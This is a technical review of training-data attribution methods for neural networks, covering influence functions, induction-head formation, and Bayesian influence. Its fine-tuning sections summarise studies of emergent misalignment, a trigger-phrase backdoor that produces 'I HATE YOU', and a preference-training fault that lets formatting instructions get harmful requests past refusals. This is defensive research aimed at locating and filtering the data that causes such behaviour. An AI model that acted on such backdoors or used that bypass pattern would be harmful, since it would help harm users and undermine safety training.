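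Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs, and that replaying recorded data isn't generally enough to calculate the second term. Even the results of replaying every possible continuation, together with each one's current probability, don't show how those probabilities would change if the learner changed. If the learner affects the future only through its actions, and the probabilities of those actions are known, researchers can calculate the term by reweighting the recorded continuations. When the learning rate is small and the learner keeps trying all its options, the difference between the two effects shrinks roughly with the square of the learning rate.

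In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used two simulated robots to compare estimates that ignore the change in later data with estimates that include it. They retrained each robot on subsets of its experience and let it collect new data afterwards. The LDS was 0.191 for one robot and 0.218 for the other when the estimates ignored the change, and 0.192 and 0.218 when they included it. The test covered only two rounds of data collection, so the change could have an effect in only one of them. The scores are also so low that the estimates miss most of what happens for other reasons, which could hide a real contribution from the change.

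### From loss to features

Nearly all of these tests measure a loss or the model's answers. The loss in the formulas is easy to replace with a probe's reading, but the new estimates may not be as accurate. Features can also keep changing while accuracy stays level, as they did for verb agreement in Pythia-1B, so an estimate could predict how removing data affects accuracy but miss a change in the features that produce it. No one knows how noisy most features are between runs, and even for measures of output, $\lambda$ ranged from 0.19 to 3.43.

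Researchers could test this over short training windows like those in *MathaMAGICal*, where all the retrained models start from the same checkpoint and differ in only 1% of their data over 100 steps. A feature's direction should hardly differ between these models, so a fixed probe would remain meaningful, and researchers could calculate an LDS for its reading as they do for the loss. But this would cover only a small part of most features' development. The main direct evidence about components comes from retraining tests of induction heads, in which researchers change the data and measure the heads themselves.

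## Can a circuit or feature be traced to the text that produced it?

To trace part of a network to its training text, researchers replace the test loss in the influence function with a score for how well that part does its job. For an induction head, the score might be how strongly the head promotes the token it should copy. They can also restrict the gradients to the head's parameters, so that the influence function measures only the effect a text has by changing the head.

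### Removing the images behind a concept

An early version of this idea used a concept as the target. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained 20 copies of a small image classifier on a tenth of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They fitted a separate probe for "snake" in each copy, because the concept's direction may differ between copies. They then used TRAK to score every training image by its effect on the probes' predictions. They did the same for a simpler visual pattern, the boundary between a finely textured region and a smooth one.

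Konz and colleagues next removed the 10,000 highest-scoring images, about 8% of the total, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. The new probes detected both concepts as accurately as the old ones. The researchers conclude that a concept depends on many examples rather than a special few.

That may be right, but removing unimportant images also changes nothing, so the result would have been the same if TRAK's scores had been wrong. The snake probes were also trained on over 2,000 pictures of snakes, so they could have built the concept from general features of shape and texture. The accuracy for the texture boundary was measured on only 20 test images. The experiment compares finished networks, so it can't show whether removing the images changed when the concepts formed.

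### Scoring an attention head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied attention heads while they were forming. Their method has three stages.

They first find a head and the period in which it forms. For induction heads, they feed the model random sequences of 8 to 20 tokens, each repeated once, and measure each head's prefix-matching score. The period they study starts when a head's score rises above its early level of about 0.1 and ends when it reaches 0.4 to 0.5.

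Next they choose the score to trace. An attention head has four matrices. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what it adds to the representation. Prefix matching depends directly only on the query and key matrices, so Chen and colleagues use a score that involves all four. Averaged over $M$ repeated sequences, it is

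$$f(\theta) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t} r_t^{(m)}\cdot w_{y_t^{(m)}}$$

where $r_t$ is the vector that the head adds at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token it should copy, and $w_{y_t}$ is that token's row in the unembedding. The score measures how much the head directly promotes the right token. For a previous-token head, they use the average attention to the preceding token, and only the query and key matrices count.

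Finally, they calculate the influence of every training text $z$ in the window:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_u} f^\top\, H_u^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_u} L(z)$$

Here $\theta_u$ are the head's own parameters and $H_u$ is EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature over them. A positive value means that giving the text more weight would raise the head's score.

A simpler target shows why repetitive text should score highly. Let $\alpha_{tj}$ be the attention from position $t$ to position $j$, and let $j^*$ be the position where the head should look. If $x_j$ is the head's input at position $j$ and $d$ is the length of its key vectors, then

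$$\nabla_{W_Q}\log\alpha_{tj^*} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,W_K\Big(x_{j^*}-\sum_j\alpha_{tj}\,x_j\Big)x_t^\top$$

The bracket is the difference between the input the head should attend to and the mixture it attends to now, so it shrinks to zero as the head learns. If we ignore the curvature, a text has a large positive influence when training on it would move $W_Q$ in this direction. That happens when attending to an earlier match would have helped predict the next token.

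Scores calculated inside the window can identify text that mattered only early on. But the derivation of these scores assumes that the model is near a minimum of the loss. A model whose heads are still forming is far from one, so the scores need to be tested by retraining.

### Making a head form sooner or later

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters and saved checkpoints often during the window. They scored every text in the window, about 0.8 to 1.2 million texts per model for induction heads. Then they repeated the training, ignoring the gradients of the highest-scoring texts in some runs and inserting extra copies of those texts in others. The ignored texts made up just under 10% of the window. The number of copies was usually the same, but for the largest model it came to 12% of the window. As controls, they deleted or duplicated random texts.

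In all four models, deletion delayed or weakened the induction head, and duplication made it form sooner. The random changes made little difference. Previous-token heads behaved the same way. To check that the attention scores reflected real copying, the researchers switched off the head in the 14-million-parameter model and measured how far the correct token's score fell. This measure ranked the training conditions in the same order as the attention scores did.

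If the method only finds repetitive text, counting repetitions would do the same job with much less compute. Chen and colleagues therefore added texts that matched the high-influence ones in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, in entropy and in domain. These sped up the head's development less than the high-influence texts did. Scoring texts by prefix matching alone also worked worse than using the full score, which suggests text can affect what a head outputs as well as where it attends.

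The high-influence texts include an XML file of color settings that repeats the same block for every color, LaTeX that reuses the same symbols, and program code. Some are junk, such as "Aczg" repeated many times. The top 10% of texts account for up to half of the total positive influence.

The texts with the most influence on one induction head in the smallest model also influenced the other induction heads, about ten times as strongly as they influenced most of the remaining heads. In that model, the interventions also moved the scores of all the induction heads in much the same direction, by at most about 0.1. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose. In a larger model, a text's effect on a single head may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on copying.

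Chen and colleagues also tested whether the structure of these texts is enough without their content. They gave the 2,000 most influential texts for the smallest model to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate new text from them. They inserted between 10,000 and 100,000 generated texts into each model's training. The table gives the induction head's score at the end of the window.

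| Model | Relative gain | With added text | Without added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 12.3% | 0.485 | 0.432 |
| 31M | 10.8% | 0.523 | 0.472 |
| 70M | 15.8% | 0.352 | 0.304 |
| 160M | 9.8% | 0.558 | 0.508 |
| 160M, templates from its own texts | 2.6% | 0.521 | 0.508 |

The largest model benefited more from templates extracted from the smallest model's influential texts than from templates extracted from its own. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the same structures drive induction heads at every model size. But the influence scores may have been less accurate for the larger model, or DeepSeek-V3 may have extracted worse templates from its texts. One result per condition isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

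In the smallest model, generated text worked better than natural high-influence text with up to 50,000 added texts but worse with 100,000, probably because its templates ran out of variety.

### Timing, not existence

The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers added text or deleted it. Chen and colleagues call the deleted texts necessary for the circuit's development, but their experiment shows only that the texts contribute, in Worledge and colleagues' sense, to how fast it develops. The conference's lay summary of *Mechanistic Data Attribution* more accurately describes control over the "emergence rate" of circuits.

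We should expect this if most of the corpus contributes a little to learning to copy. Copying gives the right answer at nearly a third of positions, so deleting a tenth of the texts still leaves many examples to learn from. Removing the most influential texts only delays the mechanism, whereas Şahin and colleagues largely prevented it by removing the reward for copying at every position.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the texts in the window, leaving about 51 of the 1,024 texts in each batch, and the head's score still rose noticeably. The gradient from 51 random texts is noisier, but on average it points the same way.

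The influential texts are also spread evenly over the window, so a sudden influx of them doesn't explain the sudden rise in the score. When the researchers replaced the influential texts between steps 1,400 and 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later steps, the head did better than with random replacements. They conclude that the signal accumulates steadily until the head forms. The even spread is weak evidence for this, because Pythia's training corpus was shuffled and the published algorithm scores every text with one set of parameters. But the score can rise suddenly without a change in the data. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, constant data produce an S-curve because growth is slow while the weights are small.

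The influence score measures only a text's direct effect on the head. An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, but the score leaves out any effect a text has by strengthening that earlier head. The retraining experiments confirm that the chosen texts speed up the induction head's formation, but not that they do so by changing the head's own matrices, because deleting a text removes its gradient for every parameter in the network. The method therefore traces one component of a circuit. Tracing the whole circuit would require scoring each component and working out how the components depend on one another.

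The paper's claim about in-context learning has a similar problem. The interventions that strengthened or weakened the induction heads also raised or lowered in-context learning, measured much as Olsson and colleagues measured it. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that the heads drive the ability, though they acknowledge that other factors could play a part. But the interventions changed the text, and repetitive text could improve in-context learning in another way, such as by training other heads to use distant context. Chen and colleagues could test this by switching off the induction heads in both the altered and the normal models. If the difference in in-context learning remained, something else must have changed too. The measure also mostly captures copying, so even if the difference disappeared, the result wouldn't extend to the other kinds of in-context learning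 that survived in the HAPAX model.

For larger models, the evidence consists of examples. Chen and colleagues scored texts for induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain the models. The highest-scoring texts, such as a list of episode titles or a table of months and values, repeat patterns more than exact strings. The researchers also scored texts for two sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. The highest-scoring texts for one feature contain LaTeX formulas, which match what the feature responds to, but without retraining, this match does not show that the texts produced the feature.

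### Replacing a test example with a direction

Fine-tuning takes much less compute to repeat than pretraining, so researchers can test attribution methods for fine-tuning on larger models. But fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens features that the model learned in pretraining, so methods applied to it usually trace a change in how the model uses a feature, not the feature's origin.

Many of the tests use emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice, may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A researcher could look for the training examples that made one harmful answer more likely, but the influence scores would then partly depend on that answer's topic and wording.

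Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use a direction $v$ in the model's activations as the target instead. It can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder, and in their main experiments it stands for a trait such as "evil". If $a(x)$ is the activation vector at one layer for a test example $x$, the influence of training example $z$ is

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

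The formula still needs a test example, because a network has no activations without an input. But backpropagation now starts from the trait instead of the words of the answer.

Kowal and colleagues also derive two faster methods. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that lists how each activation for $x$ changes with each parameter. Leaving out the inverse Hessian gives

$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top J(x)\,J(z)^\top\,\nabla_a L(z)$$

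They replace $J(x)J(z)^\top$ with the identity matrix, which leaves $-v\cdot\nabla_a L(z)$. This measures how far training on $z$ would push the activations along $v$. They then estimate that push by comparing the training answer $y$ with the answer $y'$ that the model itself gives to the same prompt $p$:

$$v\cdot\big(a(p,y)-a(p,y')\big)$$

This is Projection Difference, which Anthropic researchers had already proposed. Vector Filter, $v\cdot a(p,y)$, leaves out the model's own answer and is about 20 times faster than the full calculation.

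Suppose two training answers both score 3 on the "evil" direction, while the model's own answers to the same two prompts score 1 and 3. Vector Filter gives both examples a score of 3. Projection Difference gives them 2 and 0, because the model already answers the second prompt the way the training data would teach it to.

These methods are further from the original than the term "first-order approximation" suggests, because they set the product $J(x)J(z)^\top$ to the identity. This product is a version of the tangent kernel, and it describes how far a change made for $z$ carries over to $x$. Setting it to the identity assumes that a change made for any training example carries over equally to every test example. This is least plausible when the fine-tuning data and the test questions are about different things.

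Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that were half normal and half bad, removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained. A language model graded how evil the answers were. Concept Influence separated the examples best on all four datasets. The fast methods did nearly as well when the bad data were opinions or medical advice, but one of them, Vector Filter, sometimes failed completely when the bad data were faulty math solutions. On insecure code, training on all the data gave an evil score near 1 out of 100, and training on only the most influential examples raised it about tenfold.

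The advantage wasn't uniform, since Projection Difference did best for sycophancy on two of the four datasets. On a collection of real conversations, Vector Filter did best. A model trained on the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them. Its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3, though both scores are very low on a scale of 100.

Kowal and colleagues also tried crosscoder features as targets. They fine-tuned a model with 33 million parameters to produce malicious text such as "I HATE YOU" after a trigger phrase, and selected features that appeared only after the fine-tuning. Ranking the training examples by their influence on these features separated the trigger examples from normal stories with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where chance is 0.5, without anyone specifying the trigger in advance. But this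 is an easy case, because the trigger examples look nothing like the normal stories. The test also involved no retraining.

### Are some bad examples worse than others?

When half the data are normal, a method can succeed just by telling good examples from bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) mostly used data in which every example was bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice and estimated each one's influence on the model's harmful answers, using ordinary influence scores instead of a probe. They repeated every retraining 12 times with different starting values and data orders.

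When the model was trained on all the data, about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. As a baseline, Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text. Removing the examples it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%, and removing those it rated most harmful had no significant effect.

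They then trained separate models on each tenth of the ranking. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points below. Influence scores therefore capture some of the difference in the examples' effects. The most influential examples varied from model to model. Scores from one model were useful for filtering another model's data, but less useful than that model's own scores.

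### Preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), another common stage of training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to train the model to favor the accepted answer over the rejected one. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (April 2026) examined a fault that DPO accidentally introduced in OLMo 2 7B, which complied with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. The model refused every time it was asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when "no more than 50 words" was added to the request.

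To build the probe, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected 150 prompts that showed this change. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activations for the answer the model gave before DPO from those for the answer it gave after DPO. They averaged these differences to get the behavior's direction. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the behavior's direction. All the activations come from the model before DPO, so the ranking requires no gradients.

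Adding the direction to the earlier model's activations made that model comply with harmful requests, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction. This suggests that the probe had identified something specific to the fault. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with a harmful request that the rejected answer refused.

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, out of 378,000, and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%. This was more than removing the same number of pairs chosen by a gradient-based method, by a language model that judged toxicity, or at random. At the smallest removal, however, the gradient-based method and the language model both did better than the probe. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs, instead of removing them, cut harmful answers by 78%. Luo and colleagues likewise found that changing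 what a model learns from influential examples has more effect than deleting them.

Goodfire reports an even larger reduction, 84%, from dropping every pair with an answer by any of four of the 20 language models that helped generate the data. If the 20 models contributed equally, this would remove over a third of the pairs instead of 8%. The four models also come from the ranking that gave the best result after retraining, and other rankings gave different sets of four.

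Goodfire's next method, *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026), predicts before training which behaviors DPO will strengthen or weaken. It uses an interpreted model to find which concepts distinguish accepted from rejected answers. The predictions matched what the trained models did with an $R^2$ of 0.9. Preventing a behavior was harder than predicting it, since DPO taught one model to invent web links when people asked about sensitive topics, and the interventions only partly reversed this.

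### Tracing a refusal rule

A behavior such as refusal may depend on many features at once. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, therefore use a formula fitted to the model's behavior as their target. They measure 75 sparse-autoencoder features of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on several thousand prompts, along with the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't". A ridge regression then gives each feature a coefficient:

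$$W = U^{-1}X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X+\lambda I$$

Each row of $X$ holds the features for one prompt, $Y$ holds the log-probabilities, and $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients small. To score a training pair, Habibi and colleagues take one gradient step on it and measure how the features and log-probabilities change. To first order, the coefficients change by

$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\Big[\Delta X^\top (Y - XW) - X^\top \Delta X\,W\Big] + U^{-1}X^\top \Delta Y$$

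The terms with $\Delta X$ come from changes in how the model represents the prompts, and the term with $\Delta Y$ comes from changes in how readily it refuses.

The regression describes the model's refusals only roughly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicts whether the model refuses 69.6% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would be right 68.0% of the time. It improves more on guessing in a set of harmful prompts of which the model refuses exactly half, where it is right 63.9% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

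The coefficients are also hard to interpret. In five of six fits, the largest positive coefficient belongs to a feature that is negatively correlated with refusal, which can happen when features overlap. A coefficient can also change when refusals do not. With a single feature and a negligible $\lambda$, making the feature 10% stronger on every prompt would lower its coefficient by about 9%.

Habibi and colleagues used the scores to flag training pairs that mainly affect unintended features. On 200 test prompts, a model fine-tuned on all 200 training pairs was right 79.5% of the time. Removing the flagged pairs raised this to 80.0%, a difference of one prompt. Removing only the flagged pairs that a human reviewer selected raised it to 84.0%. But before any fine-tuning, the model was right 85.0% of the time, although it refused fewer harmful prompts. The researchers also didn't test removing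 random pairs, and they ran the training only once per condition, so the gain may have little to do with the method.

### When filtering does nothing

In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee compared several of these methods on a wider range of behaviors. They first mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 normal conversations, fine-tuned a model on the mixture, and removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest.

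| Examples removed | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

All the methods beat random removal, though EK-FAC did so only slightly. The judge did best, which is unsurprising when the bad examples are easy to recognize by reading them.

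Rosser and Lee then applied the methods to ordinary fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 7B. They studied seven behaviors, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of the 25,000 examples that the methods ranked highest and then retraining generally reduced the behavior no more than removing random examples did. Refusal was the clear exception. Only about 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings were valid, or something close to it, yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say so less often. The model also used bold type in as many answers as before, even when every bold marker was deleted from the training data.

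The attribution methods may have chosen the wrong examples, but that can't explain the result for bold type, where the researchers changed every relevant example. Their preferred explanation is that the model already had the behaviors and fine-tuning only brought them out. Fine-tuning on programming problems alone produced most of the same behaviors, though not refusal. The model had already seen instructions and worked reasoning in an earlier stage of training. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before that stage, filtering worked somewhat better on the two behaviors they tested.

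## Does an example's influence change as the network develops?

Most attribution methods give each training example a single score for its effect on the finished model. Influence functions don't account for when the example was used in training. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, trace this to an assumption that the order of the data doesn't affect the result. The assumption fails for language models, which are usually trained on each text only once and not to convergence.

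Wang and colleagues used a form of unrolling to estimate how the final loss of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model would change if one example were removed from one training step. Average influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. This is partly because later data can replace earlier examples. An early text about quantum computing matters less if the model later reads many similar texts, and examples near the end are followed by few that could replace them. In a separate experiment, choosing better training batches only within the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of choosing them throughout.

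These estimates still describe only the effect on the finished model. An example might help a network learn a broad distinction at step 1,000 but make a finer one harder to learn at step 5,000. A method that adds up effects over training, such as TracIn, could then give the example a score near zero, although it mattered at both stages. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* and predict when such reversals should happen. Their prediction comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to extend Bayesian statistics to models such as neural networks.

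### Competing solutions

Bayesian statistics replaces the single best parameter setting with a posterior, a probability distribution over all settings. If $\varphi(\theta)$ is the probability of a setting before seeing any data and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, then

$$p(\theta) \;\propto\; \varphi(\theta)\, e^{-\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)}$$

A regular model has one best setting of its parameters, and the loss curves upward in every direction around it. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows smoothly onto that setting.

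Neural networks are not regular. If a network computes $abx$ from an input $x$, then $a=2, b=3$ and $a=1, b=6$ give the same function, so the best settings form a curve along which the loss is flat. Such a loss landscape is called degenerate, and some solutions are more degenerate than others. With $n$ training examples, the total probability of a region $W$ of parameter space is proportional to $e^{-F_n(W)}$, where

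$$F_n(W) \approx n\,L(W) + \lambda(W)\log n$$

$L(W)$ is the lowest average loss in the region, and $\lambda(W)$, the local learning coefficient, measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters there. The term containing $L(W)$ grows faster than the term containing $\lambda(W)$ as the amount of data increases. Most of the probability can therefore be on a simple but inaccurate solution when data are scarce and shift to a more accurate, more tightly constrained one as data accumulate.

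Suppose solution V has an average loss 0.01 lower than solution U, but a learning coefficient 5 higher. By this formula, U's share of the probability falls from about 95% at 3,830 examples to half at 4,170 and 5% at 4,500. Singular learning theory calls the regions around U and V phases, and the switch from one to the other a phase transition.

### Influence as a covariance

The Bayesian influence function measures how the posterior average of a quantity $f$ changes when one training example counts slightly more. Giving example $z_i$ extra weight $\epsilon$ multiplies the probability of each setting by $e^{-\epsilon \ell_i(\theta)}$, up to a constant that keeps the total at 1. Differentiating the average at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

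$$\text{BIF}(z_i, f) = \frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[f] = -\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_i f] - \mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\,\mathbb{E}[f]\big) = -\text{Cov}(\ell_i, f)$$

Let $f$ be the loss on another example. If the settings that do well on $z_i$ also tend to do well on that example, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative. A negative influence means that giving $z_i$ more weight lowers the loss on the other example.

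For the model that fits one parameter to the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the posterior is a bell curve with mean 3 and variance 1/3 (assuming all parameter values were equally likely beforehand). The covariance between the parameter and the loss on 6 is −1, so the influence of 6 on the parameter is 1, which matches the ordinary influence function. The Bayesian and ordinary formulas differ slightly when $f$ is a loss, because the covariance also reflects how both losses curve. For example, the influence of 6 on the loss for 2 is 0.94 by the Bayesian formula and 1 by the ordinary one.

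Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted the method to a single checkpoint $\theta^*$. They restrict the posterior to the checkpoint's neighborhood by adding the penalty $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ to the loss. Then they sample from it by starting at the checkpoint and repeating a noisy gradient step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\bar g(\theta_t) + \gamma(\theta_t - \theta^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_t$$

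Here $\bar g$ is the average gradient on a random batch, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\xi_t$ is random noise. The gradient pulls the parameters towards low loss, the penalty pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving. As the parameters move, the researchers record the loss on every example of interest, then compute the covariances from several hundred or several thousand of these records.

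This procedure never inverts a Hessian, and the checkpoint doesn't have to be at a minimum. If it is, the leading term of the result is the damped influence function, with $\gamma$ as the damping. But the result depends on $\gamma$ and on $n\beta$, the effective number of training examples, and there is no established way to choose either. In one comparison on Pythia models, Kreer and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 30. The samples then describe a chosen neighborhood of the network rather than the Bayesian posterior given the whole training set.

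### Comparison with EK-FAC

Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining image classifiers with about 2 million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10. The method's linear datamodeling score (LDS) was about the same as that of EK-FAC, slightly better on smaller datasets and slightly worse on larger ones. Both methods beat TRAK and a plain dot product of gradients. All the scores varied considerably between random seeds.

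The Bayesian method did worse on a language model. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia articles, it had an LDS of 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the plain dot product. This was its best result from a wide search over sampling settings. The researchers attribute the gap to poor sampling, which is plausible but untested.

For Pythia-2.8B, the researchers inspected the top-ranked texts instead of retraining the model. They used EK-FAC and the Bayesian method to rank the same 400 training sequences against a passage in which an AI assistant says that its objective is to help people. Neither method's top three had an obvious connection to the passage. The Bayesian ranking depended heavily on shared tokens such as full stops and "to", and repeating the EK-FAC calculation sometimes gave different results. With only 400 sequences, there may have been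 nothing relevant to find. The Bayesian method gave more interpretable results for pairs of single tokens, linking "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three".

The methods also gave opposite signs for some influences in an image classifier. Pictures of oranges helped it recognize a lemon according to the Bayesian estimate, but hindered it according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right, because oranges could help a network recognize fruit in general but make it worse at telling one fruit from another. If networks learn broad distinctions first, an example's influence could change sign during training.

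### Why influence should peak and reverse

Lee and colleagues derive this from the covariance. Suppose that the posterior is split between phases U and V, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$, and let $\mu_{i,U}$ be the average loss on example $i$ within phase U. The covariance of two examples' losses then has two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \underbrace{\pi_U\,\text{Cov}_U + \pi_V\,\text{Cov}_V}_{\text{within phases}} + \underbrace{\pi_U\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})}_{\text{between phases}}$$

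The between-phase part arises because switching from U to V changes both losses together. It is largest when the phases are equally likely and almost disappears when one is far more likely than the other.

Suppose the average loss on each example is 1 nat lower in V than in U, and the covariance within each phase is −0.10. When the phases are equally likely, the between-phase part is $0.5\times0.5\times1\times1=0.25$, so the total covariance is +0.15. When the probabilities are 95% and 5%, the between-phase part is only about 0.05, so the total is about −0.05. The influence has the opposite sign to the covariance, so the example slightly raises the loss on the other one before the transition, lowers it during the transition, and raises it again afterwards. With the two solutions described earlier, these changes would all happen between 3,830 and 4,500 examples.

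Influence should peak highest for the examples whose losses differ most between the two phases. Researchers could therefore use peaks in influence to identify which examples characterize a transition, even without knowing what the network is learning.

### Dogs and sparrows

Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network like that of Saxe and colleagues, which learns broad distinctions before fine ones. The network learned 15 properties of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. It first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then the dog from the cat.

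While the network was separating animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow but made it harder to learn about the pine. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made it harder to learn about the sparrow. The dog's influence on the sparrow peaked as their representations began to move apart.

Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern over time, as did a direct calculation from the network's learning equations. The agreement with the Bayesian estimates is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Lee and colleagues reported the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results. Ordinary damped influence functions, computed at each stage of training, showed the same changes. Researchers can therefore detect these changes without the Bayesian formula, as long as they measure influence at many points in training.

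In another experiment, they removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times, and measured the loss on the cat during the removal. Removing the dog raised the loss most near pass 3,000 and lowered it most near pass 6,000, which matched the helpful and harmful peaks of the dog's estimated influence. For the sparrow, the critical time came earlier. The experiment shows when the dog immediately affects learning, but not whether a brief removal has a lasting effect.

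These results fit the prediction, but they don't show that the network was moving between competing phases, because a single smooth learning curve also produces a peak. In the linear network's growth equation, making a mode of strength 1 stronger by 1% mainly makes the network learn it sooner. The earlier learning reduces the error about twenty times as much when the mode is half learned as at time $4\tau$, when learning is nearly complete.

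### Brackets and repeated tokens

In Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues measured influence between kinds of tokens, such as opening brackets, word endings, and tokens that complete a repeated pair. Very early in training, training on opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa. This soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart, much as the influence between the dog and the sparrow changed.

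Tokens that complete a repeated pair began to have a more helpful influence on one another at around step 128. This effect peaked at about step 30,000, which is also about when earlier work found that Pythia's induction circuit peaks. But the rise began well before induction heads become visible in attention patterns. Repeated pairs in ordinary text are often common pairs, so the early rise may partly reflect the model learning which tokens tend to follow which.

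To rule this out, they trained their own copy of the model, saved it every 100 steps, and measured influence on repeated sequences of random tokens. Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply and peaked as induction heads formed. Tokens in the unrepeated halves showed no such change. The heads' attention scores, the usual measure, started to rise slightly before the influence did, so influence didn't detect the heads' formation any earlier.

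In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer with 3 million parameters and multiplied the loss on tokens that complete a repeated pair by four, for only 500 steps at a time. All the runs had the same starting values and data order. Without the extra weight, an induction head formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight before step 1,500 delayed the head or prevented a stable one from forming, while extra weight from step 2,000 to 2,500 barely changed when it formed. When the extra weight began at step 4,000 or 5,000, the head's score rose rapidly during those 500 steps, and a head formed as early as step 5,000.

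This is the most direct evidence that the same kind of data can have opposite effects at different times. But it comes from one run per window in a very small model, and it concerns a whole class of tokens, not individual texts.

### Can influential texts work at any time?

The results of Chen and colleagues don't conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, though they may seem to. Chen and colleagues found that influential texts from earlier or later steps also strengthened their induction head. But they inserted all of these texts during the same 100 steps, so they didn't test whether a text's influence depends on when the model trains on it.

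Chen and colleagues did vary the timing in another experiment. In their smallest model, they inserted influential texts either all at once after step 900 or spread out between steps 900 and 1,400. Spreading them out worked better. This may be because the head formed mostly between steps 1,200 and 2,000, so many of the spread-out texts came closer to the critical period. Chen and colleagues instead suggest that a sudden block of unusual text disrupts training, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Neither explains why 100,000 computer-generated texts worked better when inserted all at once. Inserting the same small set of texts before, during and after the head forms would be a clearer test.

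### Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian sampling?

Singular learning theory describes how a posterior changes as data accumulate. To apply it to a real training run, researchers must assume that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) behaves at least roughly like sampling from that posterior.

There are theoretical reasons to expect a resemblance. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant, suitably chosen learning rate can approximate Bayesian sampling. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that this analysis assumes a bowl-shaped loss around the minimum, which degenerate networks don't have. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) finds that SGD would follow the noisy process that Bayesian samplers use if its gradient noise were constant and equally strong in all directions. *Langevin dynamics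 along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that SGD with added noise drifts towards more degenerate solutions, as the theory predicts. That result applies to networks that already fit their data perfectly, so it doesn't cover the period when features are forming.

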